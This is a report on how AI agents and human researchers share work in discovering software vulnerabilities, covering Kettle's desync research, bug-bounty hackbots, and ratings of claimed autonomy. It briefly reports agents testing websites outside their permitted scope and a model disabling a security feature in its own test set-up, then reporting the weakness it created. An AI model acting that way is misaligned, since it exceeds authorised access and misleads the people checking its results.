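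The third came from the idea that had exposed more than 200 sites. A front-end server reads requests from visitors and responses from the back-end, and may use the same code, called a parser, for both. The model's explanation was that the rule in the fragment was meant for responses, and that a shared parser would misapply it to requests. On some runs its output included the broader conclusion that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request". An attacker who controls only requests could then reach code written for trusted responses.

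Kettle named this shared-parser confusion. He saw that it explained behaviour that had puzzled him, such as servers acting on a header that belongs only in responses. The closest earlier work he found was by a researcher known as Orange Tsai, who had described a partly similar attack on the Apache web server but hadn't extended it to other products. Kettle says the system proposed the idea and he validated it, and that "neither of us would have discovered it alone".

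That seems a fair account of who did what, although the prompt that asked the model to extrapolate was also his. The importance of the idea is less certain. One setting that affected more than 200 sites is good evidence that some servers share a parser in this way. Kettle predicts that the general principle will produce many more attacks over the coming years.

### Does a person add most at one point?

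Kettle concludes that fully autonomous research is possible, and that its real value comes from putting a researcher back into the process at exactly one point, the cascade. His records of how each discovery was made give this some support. The events that led to the bank's key began with an unrelated discovery, and people and the system took turns.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Found a flaw on a site running a product from the security vendor BeyondTrust | The system |
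| Asked how to reproduce the flaw by contacting the product directly | BeyondTrust |
| Turned the answer into a new rule for flagging suspicious responses | Kettle |
| Flagged a server belonging to Meta under the new rule | The system |
| Investigated the response and saw that the idea behind it deserved a wider trial | Kettle |
| Tried the idea on other sites and broke into a login server | Two human collaborators |
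| Asked why the system had missed that server, and found the fault in the test program | Kettle |
| Confirmed an old idea on the bank's servers | The system |

People took five of the eight steps, each time in response to something unexpected from the system. Even here luck played a part, since the rule flagged Meta's server only because of a bug in the program.

"Exactly one place" is true only of a system that is already built. Before the first idea existed, Kettle had chosen the subject, the websites, the documents and the test. He also decided which kind of harm the agents should demonstrate, and chose one over easier kinds because researchers had neglected it. These choices narrowed what the system could find, though he didn't have to make them again for every idea.

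Kettle also didn't compare his results with runs in which a less experienced person did the follow-up, or in which he spent the same hours writing better prompts. He thinks some of the automated cascade's limits came from his design. If he had stored the rules for flagging strange responses as data instead of writing them into the program, agents might have added rules themselves. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, a post on PortSwigger's site, also says that the strongest results came when Kettle stepped back in. Hughes then applies this to the company's product for AI-assisted testing, so PortSwigger has a commercial interest in the conclusion that experts and AI tools work best together.

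Kettle's four years in this field would have led him to skip the fragment behind his most successful idea, because he considered a rule about responses irrelevant to desyncs. The program that split up the documents treated every sentence equally, and the model did not filter out the fragment as he would have. Once the model had stated the general principle, Kettle's experience helped him connect it to the unexplained behaviour and know where to look for earlier publications. A newcomer reading the same output might have had no way to tell that principle from the other sweeping claims that a request for extreme extrapolation invites.

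This suggests that the person in the cascade does a check that nobody has automated. Kettle's program could detect whether a request disturbed another visitor's response, but not whether an idea was new, important, or true of servers in general. If models get better at those judgements, the person's advantage should shrink. The jump from 0% to 30% on the rediscovery test shows how quickly such an advantage can change, though that test measured only whether a model could produce the idea.

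### Machine-made ideas in other research

Other 2026 accounts also describe models as better at extending an idea than at starting one. PentesterLab (2026), a training site that reviews new security research each week, discusses the firm elttam's work on Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. The researchers found six ways to make Flowise run an attacker's code, several of which got around earlier fixes. Models helped much more with exploring variants once a person had found an interesting direction than with finding subtle bugs on their own. This matches Kettle's experience that models made small connections but missed large ones. However, it is a practitioner's impression, not a measured success rate.

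People can also give a model a theory and leave it to work out the specific hypotheses. PentesterLab describes a prompt from the software company WorkOS that treats security as a set of connections that must stay intact, for instance between a credential, the person using it and that person's current permissions. The model looks for paths through the code where one of these connections is lost. This prompt would fit the flaw in the Almanac case very well, because the old export link is no longer connected to the colleague's current access. The prompt names no function or specific suspicion, but it contains much of what the consultant knew. For the same reason, it would do little to help a model find a flaw unrelated to permissions.

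A new attack can also be a combination of old ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack* reports that the security firm Calif used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find a way to exhaust a server's memory within seconds. The technique combines two known methods and affects several major web servers. This fits the forecast of a researcher quoted by the Ptaceks, who expected agents to produce variations on documented themes. It is harder to tell whether Codex came up with the idea, since a person could have suggested the combination and had Codex test it.

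Kettle's results only partly fit that forecast. The 30,000 ideas came from published documents, and most of the successful ones were new ways to cause a familiar kind of failure. Shared-parser confusion goes further because it is a cause that could produce many kinds of failure. According to the notes for the Risky Business podcast interview *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), the system came up with methods he hadn't thought of, but listeners shouldn't expect such results from a single prompt.

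Kettle could recognise the important result because he had spent years doing the work by hand, and agents are now taking over some of that work. In another project, Calif used Codex to extend a limited foothold in WordPress, the website software, to full control of the machine. Calif's researchers said the work went much faster, but that somebody still had to know what should be possible next. Discussing this project, PentesterLab asks how new researchers will develop that intuition if AI does the mechanical part.

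## How do bounty hunters and security firms share the work with agents?

Unlike Kettle, most people who look for flaws professionally are not trying to invent techniques. Bounty hunters earn money through bug bounty programmes, in which a company invites outsiders to test its products and pays for valid reports, usually only to the first person to report a flaw. Security firms charge clients for penetration tests, in which staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Both have limited hours, so choosing where to look is partly a financial decision. Their accounts from 2026 describe three main ways of sharing the work with agents.

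| Arrangement | Who picks the target | Who drops a lead | Who vouches for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that works alongside the hunter | The hunter, or the client who ordered the test | The hunter | The hunter, after repeating the test |
| An agent with one feature to test | A person, or a planning step that a person set up | The agent | Usually a person |
| A hackbot that runs unattended over many programmes | People supply a list, and an agent decides how long to stay on each target | A supervising agent | A second agent, then people |

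### Working beside an assistant

In *The Agentic Hacking Era*, Thacker (2026) describes using Claude Code as his main way to hunt for bounties. His agent works through Caido, a program that sits between the browser and a website, records the traffic and can resend any request. When the agent finds a possible flaw, it saves the relevant requests in Caido under a descriptive name. Thacker then resends them himself in Caido to check whether the flaw is real.

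Thacker found 15 vulnerabilities this way in six weeks, most of them rated high or critical. He picks the target, which he says takes "decent taste", and decides which leads to drop. Claude often wrongly reports a critical finding, and Thacker can dismiss it quickly because he has seen hundreds or thousands of real and false bugs. He also helped write the software that connects agents to Caido, so he has an interest in promoting this way of working.

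In a penetration test, the client limits what the testers can target. The Stack reports that Phil Brass and Matt South of the consultancy Atredis Partners were testing one client's systems when they found two critical flaws in vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual machines. It credits the discovery to competent testers, a good frontier model and a generous scope, which the client set.

Sometimes the person's main contribution is preparation. PentesterLab describes an experiment in which Quentin Kaiser had an agent figure out how a Netgear cable modem works and find flaws in it. The agent did much of the analysis, but only after Kaiser had connected the hardware, set up the analysis and debugging tools, and written guidance for that device. On the scale of Lbath and colleagues, this looks like A3, where a person prepares each target.

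### Giving an agent one feature

Other hunters choose a feature once and have an agent test it on every site. PentesterLab covers a hackbot builder who set up an agent to test only authentication, the part of a site that checks who a user is. PentesterLab considers this a good starting point but says it still needs much more, including separate test accounts, logs, and software that keeps the agent within its permitted scope. Some of Kettle's agents switched to websites they had no permission to test, which shows why software that enforces scope matters.

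A planning step can divide up the work instead. The tool open·kritt, which PentesterLab also describes, maps a program's entry points once, then gives each agent a single path through the code to study. Its developers run the whole process many times and measure how often it finds a known bug. When it misses one, they ask another model why, change the process and try again.

In *Beyond Fable*, the security firm SRLabs tested how much of this preparation a person needs to do. Gemma4, a model small enough to run on the firm's own machines, gave incomplete results when it got the whole job in one prompt, but it produced useful findings when the firm split the job into six small tasks that named the files to read. SRLabs then had Claude write the small tasks using only a list of the project's files. Another small model, Qwen, carried them out and produced more findings than either of two cloud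 models did from a single prompt. More findings doesn't necessarily mean more real bugs, but the test suggests that a model can divide the job without reading any code.

Loc Nguyen, who leads a penetration testing team at the security company OPSWAT, gives more credit to people. In teiss' *What we learnt from AI-driven vulnerability discovery*, he says his team first asked a frontier model to find flaws in large codebases. This worked on small samples, but on real projects the model reported flaws that nobody could reach or that required administrator access to exploit. The team then split the work into stages, such as mapping where outside input enters and checking permissions. People decided where to look more deeply, and an expert reviewed every report. In a few months this process produced 18 published vulnerabilities in 12 software ecosystems.

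Nguyen concludes that method matters more than the choice of model. However, his team changed its method and its level of human review together, and he gives no success rate for either approach, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. PentesterLab also reports a case that suggests the opposite. The bug-hunting firm Winfunc found six flaws in the web server NGINX with two recent open models, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. It is now removing detailed instructions from its system. Earlier models needed those instructions to trace how outside input reaches dangerous code, but newer ones can do much more of that reasoning without them.

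An agent that works alone on a feature also decides when a lead is worthless, and it can be wrong. In Vinyl Cache, which stores copies of web pages to speed up websites, one Claude agent missed a flaw. According to PentesterLab, another agent found it but dismissed it as a crash the server would recover from. Further investigation showed that an attacker could use the flaw to capture other people's requests and credentials.

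### Running a hackbot over many programmes

Thacker (2024), in *All About Hackbots*, defines a hackbot as an automated system that makes meaningful use of AI to find flaws in hardened live applications. The company XBOW built an early example. *Welcome, Hackbots*, published by the bounty platform HackerOne, quotes XBOW as saying it submitted 65 reports, 20 of them critical, and reached 11th place in the platform's US ranking after about three months. These are XBOW's own figures, and they count the reports it submitted, not those that programmes accepted.

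Thacker later built a hackbot with a friend known as JD, a full-time cardiologist who hunts for bounties on the side. *We built a hackbot* (Thacker and JD, 2026) is one of the more useful accounts because it describes what went wrong as well as what they found. They give the system a list of bounty targets, and it works through them one at a time. They built the first version in three hours. Eight hours later it had used a quarter of their tokens and filled a dashboard with reports, most of which turned out to be invalid when they read them.

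The instructions they loaded into the hackbot had worked well on their own computers, but there, they realised, they had been steering it constantly, telling it to leave a dull page, repeat a request or look more closely at a response. Once they started recording everything the hackbot did, they saw that it spent about twenty minutes on each target, accepted the first plausible explanation for whatever it saw, and stopped.

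They first put the agent in a loop in which each result led to new tasks. The agent began returning to leads it had dropped and sometimes proved they were real bugs. But it also spent hours on sites with almost nothing to attack, so they added a second agent, the orchestrator, to watch the first and judge each target. The orchestrator stops work on poor targets and, on promising ones, sends the first agent encouragement such as "there is definitely a bug here", whether or not that is true. People choose which companies are on the list, and the orchestrator decides how much effort each one gets.

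About 80% of the findings were still false. Thacker suggested adding a validator, an agent whose only job was to disprove what the others reported, and the false share fell to about 60%. In a batch of 100 findings with 20 real bugs, a validator that kept all 20 would have to throw out 50 of the 80 false ones to reach 60%. Thacker and JD don't say how many real bugs the validator threw out.

The hackbot improved most when it could log in. Without an account, it mostly found minor problems and bugs that someone had already reported. At one point it used 80% of its tokens trying to log in to sites that block automated visitors. Thacker and JD had another agent keep the accounts logged in on an ordinary computer, and serious findings then became much more common. Many of these were missing access checks, like the flaw in the Almanac case, and they say the hackbot could have reached almost none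 of those without an account. Their list also includes serious flaws that needed no login.

Thacker and JD had 126 findings in the first half of 2026 and rated 88 of them high or critical. Programmes accepted or were still reviewing 77, closed 35 as duplicates, and rejected 14 as harmless or not applicable. Thacker and JD count the first two groups as "confirmed real", which gives 89%. A duplicate is usually a real bug, but a report still under review isn't confirmed. If programmes rejected a fifth of the 77, the figure would fall to about 77%.

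The 89% is also weak evidence of the hackbot's own judgement. If 60% of the findings that passed the validator were false, they would have needed about 280 to get 112 real ones. They filed 126, so somebody, presumably the two of them, must have discarded about 154. They describe a system they "point at a target and walk away from", but people apparently still had to check its findings before filing them.

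Their best-known find, which gave them control of an internal Google portal for managing partner companies, also combined human and agent work. It began with a Google key that Thacker had collected during earlier research. The account credits many of the later steps only to "we", but Claude Code found the final one, a way for one administrator to raise another's privileges.

### One unpublished flaw, several searches

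These accounts rarely compare arrangements on the same bug. Eddie Zhang did, and PentesterLab summarised his results in July 2026. He used a flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for tracking network addresses. The flaw let someone with access to the application's programming interface make the server run PHP files already on its disk. Nobody had published an advisory, patch or description of it, so the models couldn't have learned about it in training or looked it up.

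Semgrep's scanner, which searches code for known patterns, missed the flaw. Strix, an open-source autonomous hacking agent, also missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Frontier models found it only on some attempts. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, in a simple harness that had it review the repository one file at a time. That review used about 120 million tokens.

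Zhang therefore supplied the project and a rule that covered all of it, without pointing the model to any particular file. PentesterLab attributes the difference to coverage, because almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file. Strix chose its own route through the code and apparently never examined that file closely enough. AISLE had a similar result with the FreeBSD flaw, which every model found when given the right function.

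Running the model locally made a review of that size affordable, but a cheap hosted model might have too. Reading 120 million tokens would cost about $3,000 at $25 per million input tokens, the price Infosecurity Magazine gives for Claude Mythos, and about $13 at $0.11 per million, the price of the cheapest model in AISLE's test.

This test is limited evidence because it covers only one flaw, and PentesterLab doesn't say how many times each model ran or how many false reports came with the correct one. Zhang knew the answer, so he could recognise a correct report at once. The flaw was also minor. MITRE's public record of it, *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), scores it 2.3 out of 10 and notes that the programming interface is off by default. An agent that starts with the most exposed features could reasonably leave such a flaw until last, while a sweep reaches it regardless of its importance.

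Zhang later ran the same harness on myVesta, a control panel for web servers, without a known flaw to look for. Within eight hours it found a new one, which the developers have fixed. This is better evidence that the method works in practice, but it is also a single case.

### The same researcher on hard and easy targets

*Testing AI for Vulnerability Research* describes about a week and a half of tests in which a researcher who writes as xclow3n varied the targets and how the work was shared with agents. Most of the tests concerned SAML, a standard that lets people log in to many services with one account. xclow3n reports having no formal background in AI and deliberately choosing some hardened targets, which lowers the success rates.

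| Approach | Who supplied the ideas | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gaps between web standards | The researcher chose the subject, and a model compared the standards and wrote variations | 23 web servers | 55 findings, 8 of which xclow3n proved exploitable |
| Question two specially trained models | A frontier model directed the others | 12 programs that read XML, a data format | 200 findings, none worth reporting |
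| Form hypotheses from the code and past flaws | A model | A SAML library and its components | 12 of 38 hypotheses confirmed, none that xclow3n would confidently report |
| Check a prepared list of known patterns and new angles | A research package built beforehand from 100 past flaws and other sources | A hardened SAML library | 18 findings, 1 worth reporting |
| The same list | The same package | A SAML library that few people had reviewed | 14 flaws confirmed in 20 minutes |

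The web-server search looked for the same kind of attack as Kettle's HTTP Terminator. Models found many cases where a server misread a request, and xclow3n worked out which pairs of servers would make such a mistake exploitable. In the XML programs, the findings were mostly real errors that no larger application exposed to an attacker. The post attributes that failure to the choice of target, since a strange reading of a document matters only if another program trusts the result.

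The last two rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because only the target changed. The same method produced 17 useless findings out of 18 on one library and found 14 flaws in another, including two that let an attacker log in without valid credentials. The comparison covers only one library of each kind, and the real gap is probably smaller than 14 to 1 because "worth reporting" is a stricter standard than "confirmed". Still, picking software that few experts had examined appears to have mattered more than any change in how xclow3n and the models divided the work.

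Who judged the results also mattered, because the frontier model sometimes switched off a security feature in its own test set-up and then reported the weakness it had created. Every finding therefore had to be checked against the real library in its normal configuration.

### When the operator knows less

Thacker wrote in March that complete beginners couldn't do this work because they can't tell false alarms from real bugs and don't know where to point the agent, though he expected them to make some money for a few months while tokens were cheap. In November, Greg Otto, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop who says he is better with words than with code, described doing it in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026). In six hours, with two free models, he found a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. The flaw could let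 an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes.

Gemini, Google's model, helped choose the target. Otto did not want an abandoned program or a Linux distribution that thousands of experts had already searched. Gemini recommended active, well-made but complex software and suggested plugins that handle files. Otto agreed, partly because he knew attackers had exploited similar software on a large scale, and chose WPIDE himself. He then followed Gemini's instructions on what to install and which piece of code to search for, without knowing what the terms meant.

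Here the model directed the search and Otto carried out the steps, which reverses the usual roles of person and assistant. Strictly applied, Lbath and colleagues' scale puts the system at only A1, because it advised while a person acted. But Otto is unlikely to have found the flaw without it. The scale can therefore give a low rating to a system that supplies nearly all the expertise.

Patchstack, a company that handles WordPress vulnerabilities, validated the report within 24 hours. So Otto overcame Thacker's first objection by leaving the final judgement to experts, and the second with the model's help and some knowledge from his job. One success doesn't show how many beginners try this and submit worthless reports.

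Experts can also miss flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers at Forescout, a security company, tested 50 models and found four zero-days in OpenNDS, which runs the login pages on public Wi-Fi networks. One was in code that the team had already analysed by hand without noticing the flaw. In 2025, 55% of the models Forescout tested failed basic vulnerability research, but in 2026 all of them passed.

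The researchers used single prompts, an open-source agent framework called RAPTOR and their own extensions to it, so people still chose the project and much of the method. People can find something new whenever they review code a second time, and the article doesn't say how long the earlier manual review took. Forescout also sells AI agents for security work, so it may benefit from publicizing the result, though the article also admits that its own staff missed something.

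Agents can also take over specialist preparation. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that was working with OpenAI, describes testing zlib, a compression library that experts have reviewed many times. According to PentesterLab, the model judged that reading the code again was unlikely to find much, so it switched to fuzzing and wrote small test programs for about a dozen entry points. One of them caused a crash, but the model dropped the lead because the crash required an unrealistic mistake by the program calling zlib. Judging such crashes takes up much of an expert's time. Trail of Bits thinks agents will let a skilled researcher audit far more code, but will also help attackers with little skill, who now need only to set a goal and supervise.

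### What bounties reward

Bounty programmes usually pay only for the first valid report of a bug, and more than a quarter of Thacker and JD's findings were duplicates. As more hunters run similar models on the same programmes, they should find more of the same bugs. In his newsletter, Thacker calls the point at which a hackbot costs less to run than it earns the "hackbot singularity", and expects owners to run as many hackbots as they can after that. This would reward hunters whose targets differ from everyone else's. The hackbot's results fit this, since it mostly found duplicates when it had access only to what any visitor sees, and did better once it could reach parts of a site that other bots may not have reached.

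Filing a false report takes the sender very little effort, but the recipient has to check it. If Thacker and JD had filed everything from the period when 80% of findings were false, they would have sent about 448 false reports along with their 112 real bugs. At 20 minutes each, dismissing the false ones would have taken other people about 150 hours. HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* says that invented reports can be hard to tell from real ones. The company offers its own validation software as part of the answer, so it both suffers and benefits from the problem.

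Programmes also receive good reports from AI. In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, Sophos, which runs a programme, describes a flood of low-quality reports alongside a growing number that are validated and reproducible. The maintainers of curl fixed hundreds of bugs with AI tools but later rejected most of Mythos Preview's reports. Forescout says HackerOne has paused some bounties because AI-assisted research is increasing the coverage and speed of discovery.

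Thacker and JD don't give their earnings per hour of attention, which would be the most useful figure for a hunter. Eleven payouts in their list add up to about $38,000, and they separately mention their largest, $15,000, for a total of about $53,000. Many reports are still awaiting payment. If checking the 280 findings took 20 minutes each, they earned about $570 per hour of checking. If each of them also spent ten hours a week for five months building and repairing the system, the figure falls to about $100, before the cost of tokens.

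It's unclear whether the hackbot found more bugs per person than the assistant did. With the assistant, Thacker found 15 vulnerabilities in six weeks, or 2.5 a week. The hackbot's 126 over about 22 weeks come to 5.7 a week for two people, or 2.9 each. Without duplicates and rejected reports, the rate is 1.8 each. The two counts may overlap, and Thacker doesn't say whether his 15 include duplicates. A hackbot can work while its owners sleep or, in JD's case, see patients, so its main advantage may be that it needs fewer of their hours for each bug.

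## How much of a claimed autonomous discovery was the machine's?

Thacker and JD say they can point their hackbot at a target and walk away, but people supplied its list of targets and apparently threw out more than half of its findings. Many claims of autonomous discovery involve a similar mix of human and machine work. Lbath and colleagues tried to sort these claims by rating the published evidence on their A0 to A5 scale.

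### How they rated the claims

They collected 53,057 papers, company reports, maintainers' accounts and news stories, and had language models do most of the reading. Two agents marked 9,859 of these as reporting a relevant result. Of those, 6,604 dated from 2024 or later and concerned real software, and agents read in full the 1,100 most likely to affect the ratings. An agent had to quote a supporting sentence for each rating, and a script confirmed that 99.6% of the quotes appeared word for word in the source. This check can't detect false claims in the sources themselves, such as a company wrongly saying that its agent needs no help.

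Each result also gets a correctness category, based on the share of delivered results that hold up. A system is "capable" if most do and "expert" if about nine in ten do, or if the share matches an expert's where that figure has been published. The top category is for "expert" results on code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years. A separate grade shows whether the evidence is the developer's own word, comes with details others can check, or has independent confirmation.

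The agents scored everything twice, once from the collected readings and once from a new search. The two runs agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether a system had reached a level. One agent then argued for higher ratings and another for lower ones. A third judged their proposals without knowing which agent had made them, accepting 34 and rejecting 30.

Two of the authors also scored the 16 most recent ratings themselves and matched the agents' autonomy level on only 10 (63%). They then wrote down the rules they had been applying, had the agents rescore everything, and reviewed every rating, confirming the level for 107 of 119 (90%). By then the agents had the authors' rules and the authors could see the agents' answers, so the 63% is closer to a blind test, though it covers few cases. The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of the ratings they both made, so another team would probably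 rate some cases differently.

The scoring agents were Claude models. Anthropic made both Claude and Mythos Preview, which has one of the highest ratings, and the authors' review is the main protection against favouritism. The paper is a preprint that hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

### From A3 to A5

Lbath and colleagues date the main steps in discovery as follows.

| Level and correctness | Date | System | What held up | Evidence |
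|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, capable | October 2024 | Vulnhuntr, an open-source tool | Zero-days that received CVE numbers | Checkable details |
| A3, expert | May 2025 | RepoAudit, a research system | 94% of reported bugs | Checkable details |
| A4, capable | June 2025 | XBOW | 72% of 886 closed reports | The developer's own account |
| A4, expert | August 2025 | A research system for Android apps | 97% of reported zero-days | Checkable details |
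| A4, expert on long-audited code | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings | Independent confirmation |

They date A5, at capable correctness, to July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI targeted unassigned outside systems without human direction and found unknown vulnerabilities in them.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, reached A4 later, in April 2026, when the Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities that an agent running on Kimi K2.5 had reported. They reached expert correctness in October.

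### A closer look at the June 2025 rating

The earliest A4 rating rests on *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW's post about how its agent reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW calls the agent fully autonomous and says it "requires no human input". CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* compares that claim with the post's description of how people guided the system.

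HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW was a start-up with limited money, so its staff concentrated on specific bug classes. They used language models and some manual work to turn each programme's rules into a list of permitted sites. (One programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automated scanners.) They then built a scoring system that ranked sites by signals such as their appearance, their login forms and the number of reachable pages. Software picked the sites from day to day, but people had decided what made a site interesting, much as Gross did when he wrote the criteria for his ranking tool. This system falls between A4, where a person supplies the target, and A5, where the agent chooses its own work.

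The 72% also needs some care. XBOW says it submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The five groups that add up to 886 are as follows.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the programme | 130 |
| Accepted as valid but mostly not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Counting the resolved, accepted and duplicate reports as genuine gives 641 of 886, or 72%. Counting duplicates is reasonable, but the rating depends on it, because without them the figure would be 433 of 886, or 49%, and a system whose results mostly fail earns no level. The post also says that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", which its own figures contradict.

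XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before submitting it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. That review doesn't lower the agent's level, but the 72% covers only the reports that staff chose to submit, so it reflects the work of both the agent and the staff. If the staff had discarded one false report for every report they submitted, the agent's own share would have been about 36%. XBOW doesn't say how many they discarded.

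Lbath and colleagues note the staff review and say that, without this case, A4 would date from August 2025. The two-month shift matters little to the history, but more to what a reader can infer about any single system from the label "A4".

### One rating, unequal help

The phrase "on a given target" can describe very different amounts of human direction. For the OpenBSD flaw, Anthropic's team supplied a whole operating system and a general request. For Copy Fail, Theori's researchers supplied one subsystem of the Linux kernel and Lee's observation about the splice system call.

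Lbath and colleagues didn't rate Copy Fail, but their definition of A4 seems to fit both that search and the OpenBSD one. Each system finished without human intervention, and nobody had pointed it to a candidate flaw. Yet Lee's observation may have been the hardest part of finding Copy Fail, and no similar observation guided the OpenBSD search. The scale covers only what people do once the agent has its target, so an idea supplied with the target doesn't lower the rating.

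Besides supplying the project, the OpenBSD team favoured memory errors and paid for about a thousand runs, which let them benefit from an agent that rarely succeeded. Neither choice affects the rating. A system can be at A4 whether it finds a flaw in one run out of two or one run out of a thousand, provided that most of what it reports is real.

### Who chose what

News coverage often omits the information needed to divide credit between human and machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that an agent from the company Hacktron AI autonomously discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Both that article and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) report that attackers began using the flaw within four days of its disclosure. Neither article says who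 picked the product or what instructions the agent received.

The table sets that case beside discoveries whose finders published more. "Not stated" marks a choice that the accounts don't attribute to anyone.

| Discovery | Project | Code region | Hypothesis | Who validated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logoff flaw in ksmbd (o3) | Heelan | Heelan chose the module, o3 the handler | Heelan chose the bug class, o3 the specific flaw | Heelan, by reading the reports |
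| Copy Fail (Xint Code) | Theori's researchers | They chose the subsystem, the tool chose the files | Lee supplied an observation, the tool the flaw | Kernel developers, who fixed it |
| OpenBSD flaw (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic's team | The model's file ratings, then the agent | The agent, with an emphasis on memory errors from the team | A second agent, then people |
| 45 bugs in V8 (Big Sleep) | Google | The latest commits | The model | V8's developers, who fixed them |
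| Shared-parser confusion (HTTP Terminator) | Kettle | A program that cut up 138 documents | A model that Kettle had asked to extrapolate | Kettle |
| phpIPAM flaw (a local model) | Zhang | A rule that covered every file | The model | Zhang, who already knew the flaw |
| WPIDE flaw (Gemini and a second model) | Otto, after Gemini's suggestions | Gemini | The models | Patchstack |
| HackerOne reports (XBOW) | A scoring system, within scopes that staff curated | Not stated | Staff chose the bug classes, the agent the flaws | Automated checks, XBOW's staff, then the programmes |
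| Control of a Google partner portal (Claude Code) | Thacker and JD | Thacker's earlier research gave the starting point | Claude Code for the last step, not stated for many others | Thacker and JD, by gaining control |
| BeyondTrust flaw (Hacktron AI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Wherever the accounts are clear, a model proposed the specific flaw, and people chose the project or built the system that chose it. The choice of code region varies most, and was made by people, models or fixed rules in different cases. A headline crediting AI with finding a bug is therefore usually right about who proposed the flaw, but often wrong if readers take it to cover the whole search. The table also leans towards people who documented their work carefully. Heelan and Theori published their prompts, so it's possible to separate their ideas from the model's.

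The validation column matters because review also affects what happens to a report. According to Anthropic's figures up to early November 2026, cited by Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that a security firm reviewed first (464 of 1,871) and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly (165 of 3,216). The reports may also have differed in severity, age and validity, so we can't attribute the whole difference to human review.

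### What doesn't get published

An agent that finds nothing in nine of ten projects can still earn an expert rating. If it produces ten reports on the tenth project and nine are real, its precision is 90%, because the nine empty searches produced no reports to count. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because anyone can check a delivered report, but nobody knows how many bugs a system missed. They record the share of targets that yielded a result when a source gives it, but it doesn't affect the rating.

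Many sources omit the number of attempts, and teams have little reason to blog about unsuccessful campaigns. If 20 teams each have a 10% chance of a notable find, two will succeed on average. If only those two publish, readers will overestimate how often the method works, even if every published account is accurate. xclow3n is a useful exception, having reported that none of 200 findings was worth sending to anyone.

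This bias distorts the dates in the ratings less than it distorts estimates of how well agents usually perform, because one genuine success is enough to show that something is possible. Lbath and colleagues advise people who use these systems to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. They label this as a deduction that hasn't been tested against the records, and they don't estimate how many failed campaigns are missing.

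People who receive reports see some of the failures that senders leave out. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the reports that curl received in 2025 proved valid, while the maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed 97% of theirs. Curl's maintainer complained in 2025 that most reports were invalid, but by October 2026 he described a high volume of good ones. Differences in how carefully senders check their findings probably explain part of that range, since a careful vendor and a stranger who pastes in a chatbot's answer can use the same model.

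Vendors also write most of the accounts of their own systems. To test whether this affected their results, Lbath and colleagues dropped every result that rested only on the developer's word. Discovery then reached A4 in August 2025 instead of June, and 13 of the 16 combinations of task and type of access had reached A4 or higher, down from 14. Their overall findings therefore don't depend on unsupported claims about whether the bugs were real.

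Claims about autonomy are harder to test than claims that a flaw is real. A maintainer can reproduce a crash, and a security firm can tell whether a report describes a real flaw, but neither can tell from the report whether somebody gave the agent a hint. The 90.6% for Mythos Preview is good evidence that its findings were real, but readers mostly have to rely on Anthropic's description of how little the team steered it. Complete logs and operator prompts would let outsiders check that description.

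### What the public records can tell

Public CVE records may be no better than company blogs for counting AI discoveries. Lbath and colleagues found that organisations published 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as finder, and the share was between 2.4% and 2.8% in each quarter.

That is a lower bound, because most records don't name a tool, and only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder at all. Even if all 2,290 exist only because of AI, they account for less than 5% of the increase over 2025. Unlabelled AI finds could explain much of the rest, but we can't tell how much from the records. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) says AI finds are also undercounted because records have no standard field for AI involvement and because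 large cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

The label also gives little information about who did what. Lbath and colleagues count a record if its credit, or a vendor's published list, names an AI system or the company that runs it. That rule doesn't distinguish an agent that searched a whole operating system alone from a tool that followed an expert's lead. Someone in Otto's position could be credited under his own name with no sign that a model had directed him.

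Credits point to a change in who is finding flaws. The number of people and organisations credited in records rose from 3,987 in the first ten months of 2025 to 10,326 a year later. Finders not named in any earlier record since 2018 received 70% of the 2026 credits, up from 51% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues suggest that AI tools are opening the work to people without a track record. That is plausible, but a new name may also belong to a company that has just started crediting its product.

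### Why flaws found by AI look more serious

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) compared the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries with all the others. Help Net Security reports that half of the likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. For January to August 2026, Google rated 39% of the likely AI discoveries low risk and 58% medium risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others.

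Google's researchers said the pattern "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems". According to Infosecurity Magazine, those programmes point agents at critical infrastructure and don't run broad scans. Another possible explanation is that models are especially good at finding dangerous bugs.

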